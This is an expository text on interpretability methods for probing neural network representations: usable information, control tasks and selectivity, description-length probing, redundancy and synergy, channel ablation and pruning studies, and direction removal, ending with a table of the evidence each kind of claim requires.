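With logistic probes, the usable information about a is 1 bit in the layer that copies the inputs and 0 bits in the scrambled layer. If the layer after u and v computes p = ReLU(u − v) and q = ReLU(v − u), a logistic probe can read a from these units because p + q = a, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information with a stays at 1 bit, while mutual information with the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5 because x₁ and x₂ now have the same activations.

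This rise doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which concerns an ideal decoder. An ideal decoder could compute p and q from u and v itself, so the extra layer would not help it, but a logistic probe can't compute them. If V also contained every decoder that computes p and q and then applies a logistic probe, the extra layer could not increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. Label scores in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 probably rise with depth for the same reason.

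Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the decoders' log-probabilities are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, with a constant that depends on how flexible the decoder family is.

The score still depends on the choice of V, the set of allowed decoders. A linear probe can compute roughly what a single unit in the next layer can, but the rest of the network can compute more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version of the score, which measures how much a representation gives the decoders in V beyond what another variable already provides. This version would be a natural way to compare BERT with fastText because its definition includes the limits of the probe.

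### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn much of the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by training the same probe on meaningless labels. For part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45, drawn in proportion to how often the tags occur, and the word kept that tag in every context. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

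They applied the method to the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Using fewer hidden units reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not. Dropout switches off random units during training.

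Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe even if that layer represented parts of speech less well.

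Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Much of knowing a language is memorising facts about words, so it isn't clear why a probe should be penalised for learning them. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it gives a word like "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb.

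*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem. Its probe gets the answer from the language model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier on the vectors. The probe reached 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's tests had suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since a representation that identifies words clearly makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

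Control tasks remain in use. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still rely on something correlated with the property rather than the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes a little too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

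The control therefore has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching would succeed, where patching means copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run of the model. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Position alone doesn't explain the probes' success, because all 50 in the main analysis had a higher AUC than their controls, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

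### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed directly measuring the effort needed to extract labels from representations. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message. The receiver needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

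One way to account for the probe's complexity is to send the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode and decode the next block, and repeat this until all the labels are sent. If a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks take more bits. Another way is to encode the probe's weights explicitly, with a method that uses fewer bits for simpler weights.

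Suppose there are 1,024 labels in two balanced classes. The table compares two representations whose final probes are equally good.

| Block | Labels | Bits per label, easy representation | Bits per label, hard representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 512 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| **Total bits** | **1,024** | **192** | **346** |

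The total description lengths differ by a factor of 1.8, although accuracy in the last block would not distinguish the representations. Random labels for each word also take many bits to transmit, because the probe has to learn every new word's label separately. Voita and Titov used a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and reported that the description-length method does not need the careful tuning that selective probes need.

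Description length depends on the amount of data, the order of the examples and the kind of probe. It therefore measures something slightly different from usable information, which assumes that the best decoder in the family is known. If labelled examples are scarce, description length is probably more relevant.

### Redundancy and synergy

Even a readable property may not belong to any particular unit. In the scrambled layer, u and v each carry 0 bits about a, but together they carry 1 bit, which is called synergy. If two units are both copies of a, each carries 1 bit and together they still carry 1 bit, which is called redundancy.

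Partial information decomposition is an attempt to separate these effects. It divides the information that two units T₁ and T₂ have about Y into a redundant part R, a part unique to each unit and a synergistic part S:

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(T₁;Y) = R + U₁ and I(T₂;Y) = R + U₂

Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

S − R = I(T₁,T₂;Y) − I(T₁;Y) − I(T₂;Y)

Synergy minus redundancy is 1 bit for XOR and −1 bit for the two copies. It is zero if a pair has equal amounts of both. The three mutual informations do not determine all four parts, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they have not agreed on one.

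Ranking units by their mutual information with the label can therefore score a unit too low or too high. Units u and v get the lowest possible score, although setting u to zero destroys all the information about a. Two copies both get the highest score, but a network can often lose one of them without harm.

In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested such rankings by removing units in order. They trained small networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units on MNIST, using 50 random starts. For each unit, they measured the mutual information between the digit and whether the unit was active. This was a useful guide to which units mattered in the first layer of the networks trained with dropout. Compared with removing 80 random units from that layer, removing the 80 least informative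 left accuracy 21.9 percentage points higher, and removing the 80 most informative left it 47.4 points lower.

The ranking failed when Amjad and colleagues applied it to both layers together. Units in the first layer had lower scores, so removing the lowest-scoring units first mostly destroyed the first layer, on which the second depends. In the dropout networks, this was worse than removing units at random. Scores also had little relation to importance in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In the first layer of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing units in either order was no better than removing them at random, and they suggest that synergy may be the reason.

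*Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning* (2024) describes a method for making networks smaller that chooses units so as to preserve the mutual information between the activations of adjacent layers, instead of ranking units individually. This handles redundant units better, because a second copy of a unit adds no information to a set that already contains the first.

### Observed dependence and computation

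Two identical units have the same mutual information with the output even if the next layer uses only one of them. A researcher can find out which one it uses by setting each unit to random values independently of the other, because then only the unit that the next layer uses has any mutual information with the output. Effective information applies this idea to a whole layer. It is the mutual information between the layer's input and output when the researcher draws the input uniformly from all its possible values. The drawback is that many of those values may never occur when the network runs normally.

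A small experiment from an AI alignment research sprint shows how little one can conclude without such an intervention. The team wanted to measure whether two networks do the same thing internally. They trained small networks on two functions of five bits. The simple function returned the first bit, and the complex one returned a random but fixed bit for each of the 32 inputs. They divided the mutual information between two layers by the layers' joint entropy. This ratio is 1 when each layer determines the other. They then averaged it over all pairs of layers from two networks.

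The team expected the networks trained on the complex function to resemble each other more, because memorising a table seems to leave less choice of method. The networks trained on the simple function did seem able to discard more information about the input. The final layers of the complex networks may have shared slightly more information with each other, but the team found the plots hard to interpret. They had chosen the training threshold and the tolerance for treating two activations as equal fairly arbitrarily, and they thought the results reflected on their experiment as much as on their theory.

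The ratio also has the usual problem with comparing networks by mutual information. Any two layers that keep all 32 inputs distinct get a ratio of 1, even if their networks compute different functions.

### Knocking out informative channels

Issitt and colleagues found that information about the label was concentrated in fewer channels in trained VGG and ResNet classifiers than in untrained ones, especially in late layers. To test whether the networks needed these channels, they ranked the channels in each layer by mutual information with the label and set the top ones to zero, removing enough to account for 30%, 50% or 70% of the layer's summed scores. For comparison, they removed the same number of either random or low-scoring channels.

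Removing the most informative channels consistently reduced accuracy the most. Rescaling the remaining activations to restore the layer's total activation gave a similar result. This rules out the loss of total activation as the explanation, but informative channels may also have larger activations or stronger connections to the next layer. Comparing them with equally active but less informative channels would be a better test.

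They then removed the channels that were most informative about a single class. In VGG-16, removing the channels behind 5% of the summed scores, usually six to eight channels, lowered accuracy on that class by about 1.5% to 2%, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for the controls. Removing the channels behind 30% of the scores lowered accuracy by 7% to 19% on the most affected classes, while random removal lowered it by about 0.5% to 1%. Issitt and colleagues conclude that other classes were unaffected, but they evaluated only predictions for the target class, so that claim needs another test.

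Transplanting informative channels into a network trained from a different random start always reduced accuracy, and transplanting random or uninformative channels reduced it by a similar amount. This is unsurprising because the next layer's weights have adapted to the original channels. It suggests that a channel's role depends on the network around it. Issitt and colleagues also list shuffles and perturbations among their tests, but the main text gives no separate results for them. A shuffle would be a useful addition because giving a channel its activation from another image removes the information but keeps the usual range of values, whereas setting the channel to zero may take it outside that range.

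Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about task information in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*. They studied ResNet-18, VGG-16 and the small classifier MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. They measured a channel's task information as −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the channel's average activation and the network's margin for the correct class. They compared this measure with how well the other channels in the same layer could replace the channel.

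They removed 2,720 channels one at a time. When a removal did noticeable damage, rebuilding the channel from eight of its peers repaired a median of 68.7% of the damage. The extent of the repair correlated at 0.42 with the channel's replaceability and at 0.23 with its task information. Part of replaceability's higher correlation is built in, because both the replaceability score and the repair depend on reconstructing the channel from its peers.

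The pruning experiments provide more independent evidence. Safaai and colleagues removed many channels according to different scores and measured accuracy over a range of network sizes. Removing channels by the best score based on a channel's input signal and its overlap with peers did 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points better than using the best score based on task information, depending on the network. On VGG-16, however, removing channels with small weights did 9.7 points better than using their best score.

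The two studies are probably compatible. Issitt and colleagues removed many informative channels at once, so copies of the same information tended to disappear together. Safaai and colleagues asked which channels a network can lose while the others remain. The studies also used different datasets and measures of information. A large drop in performance after removing a group of channels shows that the network needs something in the group, but not that it needs every channel.

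The redundancy term R from partial information decomposition does not necessarily solve this problem. A common definition measures how much information each of two units carries about the label on its own, and sets R to the smaller amount. Safaai and colleagues point out that R then does not depend on how much the two units overlap. In their networks, R had a correlation of 0.99 with task information and about 0.05 with overlap between units.

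### Removing a property

A property may be spread over many units, in which case it makes more sense to remove a direction than a set of units. Suppose a linear probe reads the property along the direction w. For a layer's activation vector h, the vector without this direction is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The researcher replaces h with h′, runs the rest of the network and checks whether its behaviour changes.

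A model may use a property even if removing the probe's direction leaves its answers unchanged. Suppose two units both equal a label of 1 or −1, and the network answers with the sign of their sum. If the probe reads only the first unit, removing its direction erases the label from that unit but not from the second. Every answer stays the same, although the network relies entirely on the label. A new probe trained after the removal would find the label in the second unit.

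This is why *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) recommends refitting the probe. Its probes read properties almost perfectly in networks trained on tasks such as parity, which is determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. On parity, their accuracy was at least 99.97%, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Even a nearly perfect probe with a control near chance therefore does not establish whether the network uses the property.

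One can instead keep training new linear probes and removing what they find until no linear probe succeeds. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this method to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property harmed BERT's ability to predict words. This is some of the clearest evidence that readability differs from use. But the method removes only what a linear probe can find, so it would remove nothing from the scrambled layer.

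A change in behaviour is not conclusive either, because removing many directions can damage other properties that share them or produce activations the later layers have never received. Useful controls are to remove the same number of random directions with similar variance and to check that probes for other properties still work. Suppressing thinking tokens in reasoning models needed a matched control for the same reason.

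Changing a property gives more convincing evidence than deleting it. If a researcher changes the activations for "the dog barks" to represent a plural subject, and the model then gives "bark" a higher probability than "barks", general damage is an unlikely explanation because the effect is so specific. In the scrambled layer, changing a while keeping b the same means flipping u and leaving v alone. If the output then changes as it would for an input with the other value of a, the network uses a, even though u by itself has no mutual information with a.

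### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contains information about the property | A probe's loss on new inputs is clearly below the property's entropy, and the effect disappears with shuffled labels | A dependence score whose value for unrelated data is unknown |
| A simple decoder can read it | A stated family of probes does well on new inputs, with a control for memorisation and other shortcuts, or a short description length | High accuracy from a large probe |
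| It sits in particular units or directions | A probe can read it from these alone, and a new probe trained on what remains does much worse | A ranking of single units by mutual information |
| The model uses it | Changing the property inside the network changes the output as predicted, while matched changes to other features do not | An accurate probe, or a knockout without matched controls |
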